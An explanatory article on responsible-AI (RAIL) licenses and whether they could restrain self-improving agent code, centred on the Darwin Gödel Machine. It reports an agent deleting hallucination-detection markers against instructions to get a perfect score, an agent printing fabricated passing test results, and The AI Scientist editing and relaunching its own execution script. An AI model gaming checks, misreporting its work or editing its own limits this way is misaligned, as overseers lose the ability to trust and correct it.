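# Use-restricted open licenses and self-improving AI agent code

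## What is a use-restricted license, and why would anyone put one on AI agent code?

A use-restricted license is a public license that lets anyone copy and modify software or an AI model but forbids certain listed uses, such as warfare or deliberately spreading false information. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which a volunteer group, the RAIL Initiative, drafts and promotes. Developers have mostly attached these licenses to AI models. Someone who publishes agent code, the program that gives a language model its tools and its work loop, could also use one to try to forbid unsafe experiments in which an AI system rewrites itself. Whether that would restrain anyone depends partly on what a license is and on what such an experiment needs.

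### Permission to copy

An author holds copyright in a program from the moment of writing it, and with it the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute the program. Someone who finds code on a public website may therefore read it but, outside narrow exceptions such as fair use, may not lawfully copy it into another project without the author's permission. A license is that permission. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which set out the theory behind RAIL, lists what a license needs at minimum: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives the permission, an identification of the thing licensed, and the restrictions. With public code, the author puts the license in a text file next to the program, and anyone who wants the permission takes it on those terms, without negotiating or signing anything.

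A permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0 allows any use and requires little beyond keeping the copyright notice. A copyleft license such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Neither restricts what people use the program for. A use-restricted license adds behavioral-use clauses, which list the purposes that the permission does not cover. An early and very short example is in the license for JSON, a common data format, which adds the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" to an ordinary permissive text. Contractor and colleagues remark that most users can probably convince themselves that they comply. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) list specific restricted uses instead.

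Copyleft and use-restricted licenses also differ in when their terms apply. Copyleft duties under the GPL begin when somebody distributes a modified copy, so a person who changes GPL code and never shares the result has no such duties. A behavioral-use clause applies to running the code, even in private. An AI system that rewrites itself on its operator's own computer distributes nothing, so of these kinds of license, only a use-restricted one has terms that could cover the experiment.

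### Agent code and model weights

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Agent code is an ordinary program around the model that holds the prompts, the tools the model can call and the loop that feeds results back to it. The two can be kept separate. For example, the public *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository, which contains the code for the experiment described below, includes a coding agent, tools, prompts and a script that runs the whole process, but no model. The user supplies access keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the program sends its requests to models on those companies' servers.

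Two sets of terms therefore apply to one experiment. The repository's author chooses the license for the code, and the model companies set the terms of service for the weights. A clause in one has no effect on the other. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, has the opposite arrangement. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that the BLOOM license's use restrictions cover the model and its derivatives, while the underlying source code keeps its existing standard open source terms.

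### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025 a team from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI published *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which a coding agent repeatedly edits its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so the team replaced the proof with a test.

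1. An archive starts with a single agent, a frozen model with two tools. One tool runs shell commands and the other views and overwrites files.
2. The program draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, one that solves 20% gets about 0.05, and the 50% agent drops to 0.1 once it has four working offspring.
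3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent attempted, chooses one general improvement and writes it up like a ticket in a bug tracker. The parent takes the ticket as its assignment and edits its own codebase. The edited copy is a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding benchmark in stages. On SWE-bench it faces ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, then fifty more, and the strongest agents go on to 200 tasks.
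5. The program stores the new agent and its score if the agent runs and can still edit a codebase, and otherwise discards it. An agent that scores below its parent stays in the archive, because a later improvement may start from it.

One run on SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues from Python projects, went through 80 of these iterations. It took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The rise was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks that steered the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The SWE-bench numbers also come from a subset, so they call for some caution. These results are from 2025, and the models used are several generations old by late 2026.

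In a control run where the original agent did all the editing, the score still reached 39.0%. By that comparison, 19 of the 30 points gained did not require a better editor, and the other 11 came from letting improved agents make the next improvements. A second control, which kept only the latest version instead of an archive, reached no more than 23.0%.

The system wrote a file viewer that can show part of a file, an editor that replaces one passage instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and asks a model to pick the best, all in plain Python. Anyone who copies the final codebase gets all of it and can plug in another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The Polyglot agent carried over much less well. With the same substitution, the starting agent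 scored 35.6% and the evolved agent 36.8%. Still, the gains are stored in code, so a license on the repository covers them.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change its archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents goes further by making the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same line of work as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

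### What went wrong, and who was watching

The team ran every agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the code changes, and the archive recorded each one. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior.

With very long inputs, the Claude model inside the agent sometimes printed a tool call and its result as plain text without running any tool. In one log it listed six passing unit tests that had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's plain-language account, adds that such a log then became part of the model's input, and later steps went ahead as if the tests had passed. In a side experiment, the team set the system to reduce the problem. They inserted markers into the log wherever a real tool ran, and counted it as a hallucination if the model reproduced those markers in its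 own text. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, which left the check unable to detect hallucinations. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without removing the markers. The team had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not.

They caught the deletion because they could read the stored changes. The experimenters chose the sandbox, the time limits and the reviewing, and anyone who downloads the code can technically drop any of them. In the repository, the developers warn that the software executes untrusted, model-generated code that may behave destructively, and that users accept the risk. In the paper, they discourage running the agents outside a sandbox. These warnings don't forbid anything, but a behavioral-use clause could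 make sandboxing a term of the permission to copy the code.

### Where RAIL came from

People who released AI models had faced the same problem earlier. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) write that developers usually chose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all, and that licenses with behavioral-use clauses were proposed as a middle way in 2018. The RAIL Initiative followed in 2019. Its first licenses were for source code and end-user software, and the model licenses that made RAIL known came later.

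In 2022, BigScience, an open research collaboration, released the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM under what the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* calls the first open license specifically for a machine-learning model. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under an adapted version, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. In the RAIL Initiative's naming scheme, letters after the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code, always in that order. A RAIL-MS, for example, covers a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets people relicense the work and their own versions of it, provided they keep the use restrictions. Under this scheme, an open license with use restrictions on agent code would be an OpenRAIL-S.

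Use-restricted licenses have mostly been adopted for models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, McDuff and colleagues found that RAIL licenses grew from 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022 to 24.0% in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, gives a later figure of 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, against 61.5% under open source licenses. If the two counts are comparable, the share halved while the number grew from 41,700 to about 78,000. The 2025 paper also covers 308 licenses made with an online generator, nearly half of which restricted source code. The researchers are unsure whether this points to a wider need, and the users who licensed code chose the fewest restrictions.

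### Why a license, and whom it would have to restrain

Use-restricted licenses are attractive partly because a developer can attach one in minutes by adding a file, at no cost and without waiting for a legislature to act. Contractor and colleagues argued in 2022 that regulation tends to lag behind new technology and that licenses could complement it in the meantime. Anyone who redistributes the code must also pass on the use restrictions. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Licenses* page advises developers to put a reference to the license at each modular block of source code, which would help when somebody copies only one file.

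The expense comes later, when the licensor has to find violations and pay for any lawsuit. How much that matters depends on the licensee. A license can deter people from starting an experiment, help someone detect it, or give someone the means to stop it, and how well it does each of these varies sharply among the people who download agent code.

A large company with lawyers is the easiest to deter. Contractor and colleagues point out that corporations review the license terms of the tools they adopt, and expect them to police themselves to avoid litigation. Detecting a violation is harder because the run would take place on internal machines. The licensor would have to sue to stop it, and they give an independent developer with limited resources facing a large corporation as an example of terms that are difficult to enforce. A company could also avoid the license by having engineers write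 their own agent from the published description, which it could not do with a large model. Copyright protects a program's text and not its method, and the starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was deliberately simple.

University groups usually want to publish, and their papers describe their experiments, so violations are fairly easy to detect. Norms for using these licenses already exist to some extent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, announced in *RAIL License* (2023) that authors can release the code and models from accepted papers under a RAIL. A letter to the researchers or their department would probably stop most violations without a court case.

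The anonymous individual has no legal department, and the licensor doesn't know whom to send a letter to. Money is not much of an obstacle either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with a small model costs $5, so testing 80 agents would cost at most $400, not counting the model calls that write the edits. The licensor doesn't see any of this activity. The company that serves the model receives the requests and could cut off the account, but it is not a party to the code's license, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home sends no requests to anyone. If the licensor complains, a hosting site can take down a public copy, but the individual can keep running the copy on their own disk.

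## How does an OpenRAIL license forbid a use?

An OpenRAIL license lists the uses it forbids, and other clauses specify whom the list binds and which versions of the work it covers. The best-known text is for models. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M license (2022) is dated August 18, 2022, and is meant for machine-learning models of any kind. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the Stable Diffusion license, followed four days later with almost the same wording. The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022) is a separate text for code, and its version 1.1 is dated November 20, 2022.

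Someone releasing agent code could not restrict its use simply by borrowing the model license. BigScience defined the "Model" as learnt weights and parameters, and put the programs that load or run it in a separate category, "Complementary Material". The license permits copying both, but its list of forbidden uses applies only to the model and its derivatives. BigCode, a project organized by Hugging Face and ServiceNow to build the code-writing model StarCoder, excluded source code from its own OpenRAIL-M license and released it under Apache 2.0. Neither OpenRAIL license would therefore restrict the use of an agent repository that contains no weights. That would take the Source Code License or something like it.

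### The permission

In BigScience's license, each contributor gives the recipient, free of charge, a perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable copyright license to copy, change, sublicense and distribute the work. Each contributor also grants a patent license, which ends if the recipient sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent.

The Source Code License has a shorter grant. It lets people copy the code, make derivative works and distribute both, but includes no patent license or right to sublicense. It also omits the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable", which fits with a termination clause later in the license.

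Both texts make the permission "subject to" the rest of the license. Under the Source Code License, accessing or using the software counts as acceptance, whereas BigCode required people to click to accept before downloading StarCoder. Contract law determines whether someone can be bound without explicitly agreeing.

### What counts as a forbidden use

BigScience's Attachment A has 13 restrictions. Some depend on the user's purpose, such as the ban on spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others. Others apply regardless of purpose, such as the bans on using the model to give medical advice and on any use that has the effect of discriminating against a legally protected group. Restriction (a) forbids anything that violates any applicable law. The Stable Diffusion license has the same list, except that it omits the duty to label machine-generated content and the ban on impersonating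 people without their consent.

The Source Code License has 17 restrictions under four headings: surveillance, computer-generated media, health care and crime prediction. They are the same 17 as in the RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2019), so the list predates the large language models that agent code now runs on. It doesn't restrict malware, weapons or written disinformation, and it has no general clause about breaking the law. Some of its restrictions are very broad, though. One forbids using the code to detect or infer features of a person's identity, such as their name, address or employment status. Read literally, this forbids a coding agent from checking a project's history to find out who wrote a function.

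McDuff and colleagues reviewed 77 behavioral-use clauses from seven licenses and found that nearly all simply ban a use, though a few have caveats. The Source Code License, for example, forbids diagnosing a medical condition "without human oversight" and making realistic fake footage of people without a caption, watermark or metadata file disclosing that it is fake. Clauses like these allow an activity if the user takes a precaution. A clause that let people run an agent only inside a sandbox would need the same form.

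The licenses differ in whether and how they define "use". In BigScience's license, use "may include" creating content with the model, fine-tuning it, running it, training it and evaluating it. BigCode turned this into an open-ended definition, and explains in its FAQ that use is anything to do with operating the model. The Source Code License doesn't define the word, although every restriction depends on it. Simple cases are still clear, because anyone who runs a program to predict crimes is plainly using it. It is less clear whether someone uses agent code by pasting it into a prompt as an example for a model to learn from.

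### Derivatives and outputs

Both licenses extend their restrictions to derivatives, because the restrictions would be easy to escape if they applied only to the original files. BigScience counts as a derivative any modified version of the model, and any other model built by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or outputs to make the new model perform similarly. A small model trained on text generated by the large one is therefore a derivative. BigCode's definition is wider because it drops the requirement that the new model perform similarly.

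The Source Code License uses "derivative works" in the sense of US copyright law. A rewritten agent that still contains parts of the original code would normally count as a derivative work, unlike one that engineers write from scratch using a published description.

BigScience claims no rights in what a model generates, but users are accountable for that output and may not use it in ways that violate the license. The Source Code License has no clause on outputs, which leaves a gap for agent code. Someone could have a coding agent write a separate program that predicts which people will commit crimes, then delete the agent and run the program. The license forbids using the code "to" predict crimes. The user could argue that the agent only wrote software and that a different program made the predictions. The licensor could answer that predicting crimes was the purpose all along. A clause like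 BigScience's would settle the dispute by restricting how the user may use the generated program.

### Who owes what to whom

The flow-down clause applies, for example, when A publishes agent code under the Source Code License and B adds a better search tool and publishes the modified version. C, who knows neither of them, downloads B's version and has the agent read the neighbors' social media posts to predict which neighbors will commit a crime.

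- A owes nobody any policing. The license gives A several rights against violators and no duty to use them.
- B must not use the code for a listed purpose, and must not let "any third party subject to Your control" do so. That would cover an employee of B but not C. When B publishes the new version, B must include a complete copy of the license. B must also write the restrictions into any agreement that governs the use or distribution of the code, notify recipients of them, and "require" users to comply.
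- C must not use B's version for a listed purpose. B has no right to sublicense, so C's permission to use A's part of the code comes from A, and C's permission to use the new search tool comes from B. C's promise covers the whole program, because the restrictions extend to derivative works.

In this example, C broke the license and B didn't, provided that B passed on the terms and that "require" means only passing them on. If B had deleted the license file before publishing, B would have broken the license. C might then never have seen the terms, and whether the license would still bind C is a separate legal question.

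The duty to pass on the terms is fairly new for code. The 2019 version only required distributors to include a copy of the license. The drafters added the rest of the duty in version 1.1, three months after BigScience's license appeared, and their wording closely matches BigScience's.

A model license gives B more freedom. B may sublicense, charge money and put different terms on the modified model, as long as those terms contain the same restrictions. The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, though only the restrictions have to carry over, not the whole license. In its example, a company that fine-tunes a model for a commercial chatbot has to put the restrictions into its customer license. This applies even if the customers never receive the weights, because BigScience's definition of distribution includes offering the model as a hosted service. The Source Code License takes its meaning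 of "distribution" from US copyright law, which is less likely to cover hosting. A company that hosts the agent might still have duties, since the clause mentions "all of Your users", but the license doesn't define users.

### Updates and remote restriction

Paragraph 7 of BigScience's license, which comes from its earlier license for BLOOM, gives the licensor the right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise". The licensor may also update the model electronically and change its output through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

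According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience wrote the update duty with critical failures in mind, where a model caused unforeseen harm and a new version fixed the problem, but the wording doesn't limit the duty to such cases. People in the AI community pointed out that it could force users to pay for every upgrade, even when the new version was worse. Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), released that November, omitted both the duty and the right to push updates. Only the sentence on restricting misuse remained. BigCode's interim license, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, and its final version also dropped the duty.

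All of these texts kept remote restriction, but it has almost no effect on a downloaded model. A licensor who hosts the model can revoke a user's access key, but can't remotely restrict a copy on the user's own disk. BigCode says in its FAQ that StarCoder has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction.

The Source Code License goes much further on paper, letting the licensor disable the software after a forbidden use through "pre-installed or then installed disabling instructions". For this to work, the agent's developer would have to build an off switch into a program that anyone can read and edit, so users could easily delete it. An agent that edits its own code might delete it too, much as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed logging markers it had been told to leave alone.

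### What happens after a violation

BigScience's license has no clause that terminates a user's rights for misuse, even repeated misuse. Its copyright grant is irrevocable, and only a patent lawsuit ends any of the rights. The licensor can still argue that the permission never covered the forbidden use.

The Source Code License lets the licensor terminate after any of the listed uses. The licensor can also demand that the user return or destroy all copies and certify the destruction in writing, delete data collected with the software, and notify the people affected. The drafting is careless. The licensor may post a notice on its website for a year announcing that the license "was violated by the Licensor", presumably meaning the licensee. The licensor can terminate upon "the occurrence" of a restricted use, and the clause doesn't say who has to commit it. In the example above, A could try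 to argue that C's crime predictions allow A to terminate B's license as well. But deleting the license file is not one of the listed uses, so B could apparently do that without triggering termination.

### Criticisms of the drafting

In January 2023 Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes software licenses, published *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a close reading of BigScience's license. He was sympathetic to licenses with use restrictions but thought this one was unclear about who had to do what.

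He mainly criticized the flow-down clause. Distributors have to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but the license doesn't establish who can enforce them. He imagined a company, OtherCorp, that improves a BigScience model, and somebody who uses OtherCorp's version to harass Mitchell online. He didn't know whether Mitchell or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether OtherCorp would have to, or whether BigScience could sue OtherCorp for not doing so. He compared this to the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, in which the Conservancy argued that a buyer of a product could enforce the GPL without having written any of the code.

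He also objected to the wording that distributors must "require" their users to comply. He would have written "agree to comply", because lawyers recognize "agree" as contract language. "Require" also leaves it unclear whether the distributor has to warn violators, threaten them or take them to court.

In July 2023 Kate Downing, another lawyer, similarly criticized vague terms and unclear duties to police downstream users. This uncertainty affects B in the example above. A cautious company that builds on someone else's agent code can't tell from the license whether it must monitor its customers, so it might well choose code under the MIT license instead.

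Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Danish Contractor had answered part of this criticism before Mitchell wrote. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative's August 2022 announcement, they explained that enforcement is up to the licensor, and that the restrictions deter people even without active enforcement, because somebody always could enforce them. They also warned adopters that the restrictions alone might not be enough. Mitchell agreed that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well against people whom the licensor can find and hold to account. But this answer about what A may do doesn't settle what B must do, which was the point of the criticism.

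On vagueness, the drafters say restrictions must strike a balance between being too generic and being so narrow that they miss harmful cases. Someone whose use is technically forbidden but harmless can ask the licensor for an exception, but this works only while the licensor is still around and responds.

### What later texts fixed

The OECD's catalogue entry *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* (2023) describes BigCode's license as the latest in the family as of May 4, 2023. The license's wording differs at nearly every point Mitchell raised. It drops the phrase "enforceable provision" and the sentence about requiring users to comply. Anyone who shares the model must now include BigCode's use conditions, or similar ones that accomplish the same purpose. Under those conditions, people who use the model "agree" not to use it for the restricted purposes, which is the word Mitchell asked for.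 BigCode also made compliance a condition of the permission, removed "irrevocable" from the grant, and added that the document is both a license and a contract. How much these changes matter legally depends on the difference between a condition and a covenant.

This makes B's position clearer mainly by asking less of B, who has to include the terms but has no stated duty to police anyone. Mitchell had sketched a stronger license under which downstream developers would have to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations upstream, and people harmed by a violation could enforce the terms themselves. BigCode adopted none of these provisions. Its "similar restrictions" option also makes the terms less visible. According to the FAQ, a company may put them in its product documentation, as long as its contract requires customers to follow the documentation.

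BigCode defined "Harm" for the first time, though very broadly, as including physical, mental, financial and reputational damage, pain or loss. It also rewrote several of the vaguer restrictions:

| Subject | BigScience, 2022 | BigCode, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Uses that intend it or have that effect | Uses that intend it |
| Personal information | Information that can be used to harm someone | Only with the purpose of harming others |
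| Harassment and defamation | Any | Intentional |
| Impersonation | Without the person's consent | For purposes of deception |
| Medical advice | Any | Only as a substitute for professional advice |
| Law enforcement and courts | Generating information for use there | Fully automated decisions there |

Most of the changes replace a test of effects with a test of intent. Users can now tell more easily whether they comply, because they usually know what they intend. But the restrictions no longer cover people who cause harm through carelessness. That would be a serious weakness in a license for self-improving agents, because people who run unsafe experiments often mean no harm.

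The Source Code License includes none of these repairs. Version 1.1 contains both phrases that Mitchell criticized, "enforceable provision" and "require all of Your users". Its flow-down clause also refers to "the Work", which the license never defines, and its definition of "License" mentions eight sections when there are only seven. RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Licenses* page still offers it as a sample OpenRAIL-S, with a warning not to modify the restrictions without consulting a legal expert.

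Newer options cover code. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*, from March 2023, include an OpenRAIL-S license for the code behind research papers. A year later, Benjamin, Cambo and colleagues introduced a step-by-step online tool in *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*. The user picks a license type, says whether it covers a model, source code or an application, and adds restrictions from a menu.

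One example is the license that the generator produced in October 2025 for a software project called ccBT (2025). It applies to source code and defines "use", though only as "accessing and utilizing" the software. The copyright permission depends on compliance with the restrictions, and the licensor may terminate for a breach of any term, after which the user must delete the software. On these points it is clearly better than version 1.1. The project's developers chose the plain RAIL type, which bars users from distributing or modifying the software, so a developer who wanted others to build on agent code would choose OpenRAIL instead. The restrictions come from a fixed library, which held 25 clauses, 10 of them mandatory, when McDuff and colleagues studied the generator in 2025.

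## Does any license forbid self-improvement experiments, and could one be written?

None of the 25 clauses in the generator's library mentions an AI system that changes itself. McDuff and colleagues published all of them in 2025 alongside the terms of 15 existing texts, including those for BigScience's models, Llama 2, DeepSeek, Claude and OpenAI's models. Most of the licenses share at least a tenth of their two-word sequences with another license. Drafters borrow heavily from one another, so a topic that the early drafters left out tends to stay out.

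### What the mandatory clauses cover

Seven of the ten mandatory clauses forbid discrimination, use in law enforcement and the courts, deceiving the public with false information, imitating a person without consent, inferring private facts about people, medical advice from an unaccredited system, and weapons. The other three restrict software that acts on its own. It may converse only with people who have been told it is a machine and have agreed to talk to it. It may not make or end binding obligations without a human, or decide against someone's legal rights without telling them and offering an appeal.

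These three clauses come closest to a rule on self-improvement, and two of them are recent. The list of 22 clauses that McDuff and colleagues compiled in 2024 included only the one on binding obligations. But all three protect outsiders from the software's actions, and an agent that edits its own files in a sandbox and then takes a coding test doesn't communicate with outsiders or enter contracts. If it opened a paid cloud account in its operator's name, it might break one of these clauses, but the breach would be entering that contract, and the self-editing would still be allowed.

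### General wording on harm

Five of the 15 optional clauses could arguably cover self-improvement experiments. The most common of these, which appears in 25% of the 308 generated licenses, forbids intentionally misleading others, including by failing to tell end users about known dangers of the system. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent invented test results, and the clause would apply to someone who sold such an agent while hiding that behavior. It doesn't apply to a private run, which has no end users. It also gives developers a reason not to read the logs, since they only have to disclose dangers they know about.

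Another 23% of the licenses forbid any use that violates a law. This clause would cover an agent that broke into somebody else's computer, at least if the operator is responsible for what the agent did. It forbids no self-improvement experiment that is otherwise legal, because it only makes breaking the law a breach of the license as well. The malware clause, in 19% of the licenses, applies only to uses intended to harm electronic systems, so it doesn't cover accidents.

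The remaining two clauses, which nearly duplicate each other, are the best candidates for forbidding self-improvement experiments. They forbid use in connection with activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. A licensor who believes that runaway self-improvement could kill people might argue that every such experiment presents that risk. The operator would reply that the clauses give self-harm, violence and controlled substances as examples, so the drafters had more direct injuries in mind. The operator probably has the better argument, since the licensor would have to show a risk of injury from a particular run, perhaps one in which an agent learned to solve half the tasks on a coding benchmark. The clauses appear in only 14% and 13% of the licenses, and McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine how a text generator would injure anyone.

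### Terms that limit modification or purpose

A license that forbids all modification comes closer to forbidding self-improvement experiments than any of these clauses. An agent that rewrites itself makes a modified copy of its code at every step, which requires permission. The plain RAIL type chosen for ccBT does not give that permission. The Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT licenses sort AI artifacts by risk. According to McDuff and colleagues, the low-risk license allows people to make and distribute derivatives, but the high-risk license, the strictest, allows none.

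Such a license also stops a human from fixing a bug, which would defeat the purpose of publishing agent code for others to build on.

Research-only licenses, the type that users of the generator chose most often, have the opposite defect. They keep the code out of commercial products but allow universities and hobbyists to run self-improvement experiments, because those experiments are research.

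### The Llama 2 term

Meta's license for Llama 2, a family of language models released in July 2023, prohibited using the models or their output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. McDuff and colleagues summarize this too broadly, as a ban on using the model for anything except creating a Llama 2 derivative. The license allowed other uses, such as running an ordinary chatbot.

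The Llama 2 license allowed a Llama 2 model to write training data for its own next version, because it made an exception for improving Llama 2 and its derivatives. Using the same data to train a competitor's model broke the license. The term protected Meta's market position and did not depend on whether the training was safe.

The term also covered only language models, not the programs around them. Someone could have run the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop with Llama 2 as the frozen model, and the term would not have applied, because the loop would have improved the agent code without changing any language model.

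In July 2024, with the license for Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama output to improve other models. Developers who distribute a model improved this way must put "Llama" at the start of its name, but a lab that keeps the model in-house doesn't have to.

### The license of The AI Scientist

Sakana AI has reportedly attached a labeling requirement to agent code. *The AI Scientist* automates machine-learning research by proposing an idea, writing and running the experiments, and drafting a paper. The first version, which the company released in August 2024, extended human-written experiment templates. The second needs no templates. It tries several approaches, edits the code for each, scores the results and develops the most promising approach further. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) announces the release of the second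 version's code in an update dated April 7.

The company called the first version open source at launch, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists it under Apache 2.0. Hoang Yell's blog post *AI Scientist-v2* says the second version has a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License", which legally requires anyone who publishes something the system generated to disclose the AI authorship. Skila's catalogue entry *SakanaAI/AI-Scientist-v2* also reports a mandatory disclosure and adds that the repository supplies the wording. The entry dates the last change to the repository to December 19, 2025, so the requirement was probably in place by then.

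The drafters reportedly adapted this license from a RAIL, and the license's name suggests they used the RAIL Initiative's Source Code License. If they did, and kept its 17 restrictions, users would also have accepted those restrictions, none of which concerns self-modification.

Other accounts conflict with this one. *Sakana AI Scientist v2* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of research systems, gives the project full marks for openness and calls its license permissive. The developers wrote in March 2026 that both versions were under Apache 2.0. They may have written that before the change, or the two versions may have had different terms at different times. The license file in each copy is the place to check, since people who obtained the code under Apache 2.0 can rely on those terms for that copy. The confusion is a bad sign for a license meant to change behavior, because someone assessing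 the project's openness apparently missed the restriction, and an ordinary user could too.

The disclosure duty is similar to two optional clauses in the generator, one on publishing machine-made content without a disclaimer and one on academic dishonesty. It works better than most use restrictions in one respect, because a violation leaves public evidence. Anyone who suspects that the system wrote a paper can check whether the paper discloses it. Researchers can comply by adding one sentence to the paper.

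However, the duty applies only to the paper, so a user could run the system without a sandbox for a month, publish nothing, and still comply. This matters because the system has already done something like self-modification. Sakana AI reported at launch that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script to increase its chance of success.

The safety precautions for these projects are in their README files, the introductory documents that accompany the code. In the table below, a container is an isolated environment for running software, and Docker is a common tool for making one.

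| Project | Restriction on use | Safety advice in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None in the README | Warns about untrusted, model-written code; users accept the risks |
| The AI Scientist, first version | None under Apache 2.0 | Run it in a container and restrict web access |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Disclose AI authorship, according to Yell and Skila | Run it in a Docker container |

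The advice to run the code in a container is sensible. The README of *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists dangerous software packages, web access and the launching of new processes as risks. But the same passage leaves its use to the user's discretion, and a user who skips the container loses no rights to the code.

### A sample clause

A developer who wants more than advice would have to write a clause, because the generator only offers a fixed list. There is some precedent. McDuff and colleagues interviewed a roboticist who needed terms on physical destruction that other licenses lacked, and they argue that licenses should share standard wording but leave room for such additions. Another interviewee, however, said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources to take it on.

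Parts of the standard clauses are useful for drafting a license that forbids self-improvement experiments. The military surveillance clause forbids research and development as well as deployment, so a clause can apply to an experiment that is never deployed. One of the medical clauses forbids giving advice without external human validation. Another makes an exception for internal research with independent and accountable oversight.

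The clause below uses the first two of these ideas. It is only an illustration, and no existing license contains it.

> You agree not to use the Software, or to let anyone under Your control use it, for Unsupervised Self-Modification. "Self-Modification" means any process in which an AI System changes the code, prompts or settings that govern its own operation, or the training of a model intended to replace it. Self-Modification is "Unsupervised" if the changed version runs before a natural person has read and approved the change.

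Compliance with the clause depends on whether somebody followed a procedure, and the clause avoids the word "unsafe", so users can tell in advance whether they comply. It applies to private runs, and it covers changes to training because a system could improve its successor without changing its own code. Five cases show how well it separates the experiments a cautious licensor would want to stop from the rest.

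The clause forbids a Darwin Gödel Machine run, as the licensor presumably intended, because the loop doesn't wait for anyone to approve an edit. But Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox with time limits and kept a record of every change. The clause would allow a more dangerous run of the same loop, on a laptop with access to the user's email, if the user read and approved each edit.

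Compliance would have taken the team little work, since somebody would have had to read roughly six changes a day at the pace of their main run. It is less clear whether reading them would have helped. To catch the agent that deleted the logging markers, a reviewer would have had to notice that the hallucination check no longer worked. A faster system could also produce more changes than anybody can read.

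The obvious fix is to exempt runs in a closed environment that records every change. That would allow the original experiment, but the license would also have to define "closed". The Darwin Gödel Machine sends requests to models hosted by outside companies, so its environment can't be completely closed unless the model runs locally.

**Automatic prompt tuning.** Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. Overnight, the agent writes fifty versions of its own instructions, tries each on old emails and keeps the one that produces the best answers. The clause forbids this unless someone reads all fifty versions first. Few people would consider it dangerous, and developers do this sort of thing routinely.

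Removing "prompts" from the definition would fix this case but create a large loophole. Prompts determine much of an agent's behavior, so an agent could improve its planning by rewriting a text file. Exempting small changes would not work either, because a one-sentence instruction to stop asking before deleting files matters more than a thousand lines of reformatted code.

**A coding agent that edits its own repository, with human review.** A developer working on an open source coding agent asks it to fix a bug in its own source, then reads and accepts the change it proposes. The clause is meant to allow this careful use, but read literally, it forbids it. Coding agents usually run the test suite before showing their work, so the changed version has already run before anyone reads the change.

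An exemption for testing would solve this problem, but it would also cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which runs its new agents only to test them. The licensor would have to distinguish unit tests from benchmarks, perhaps by whether the changed agent itself starts making decisions. An approval requirement would also be easy to meet without careful review. A developer who skims a 2,000-line change and clicks "approve" has complied on paper, and the licensor can't prove that the review was inadequate.

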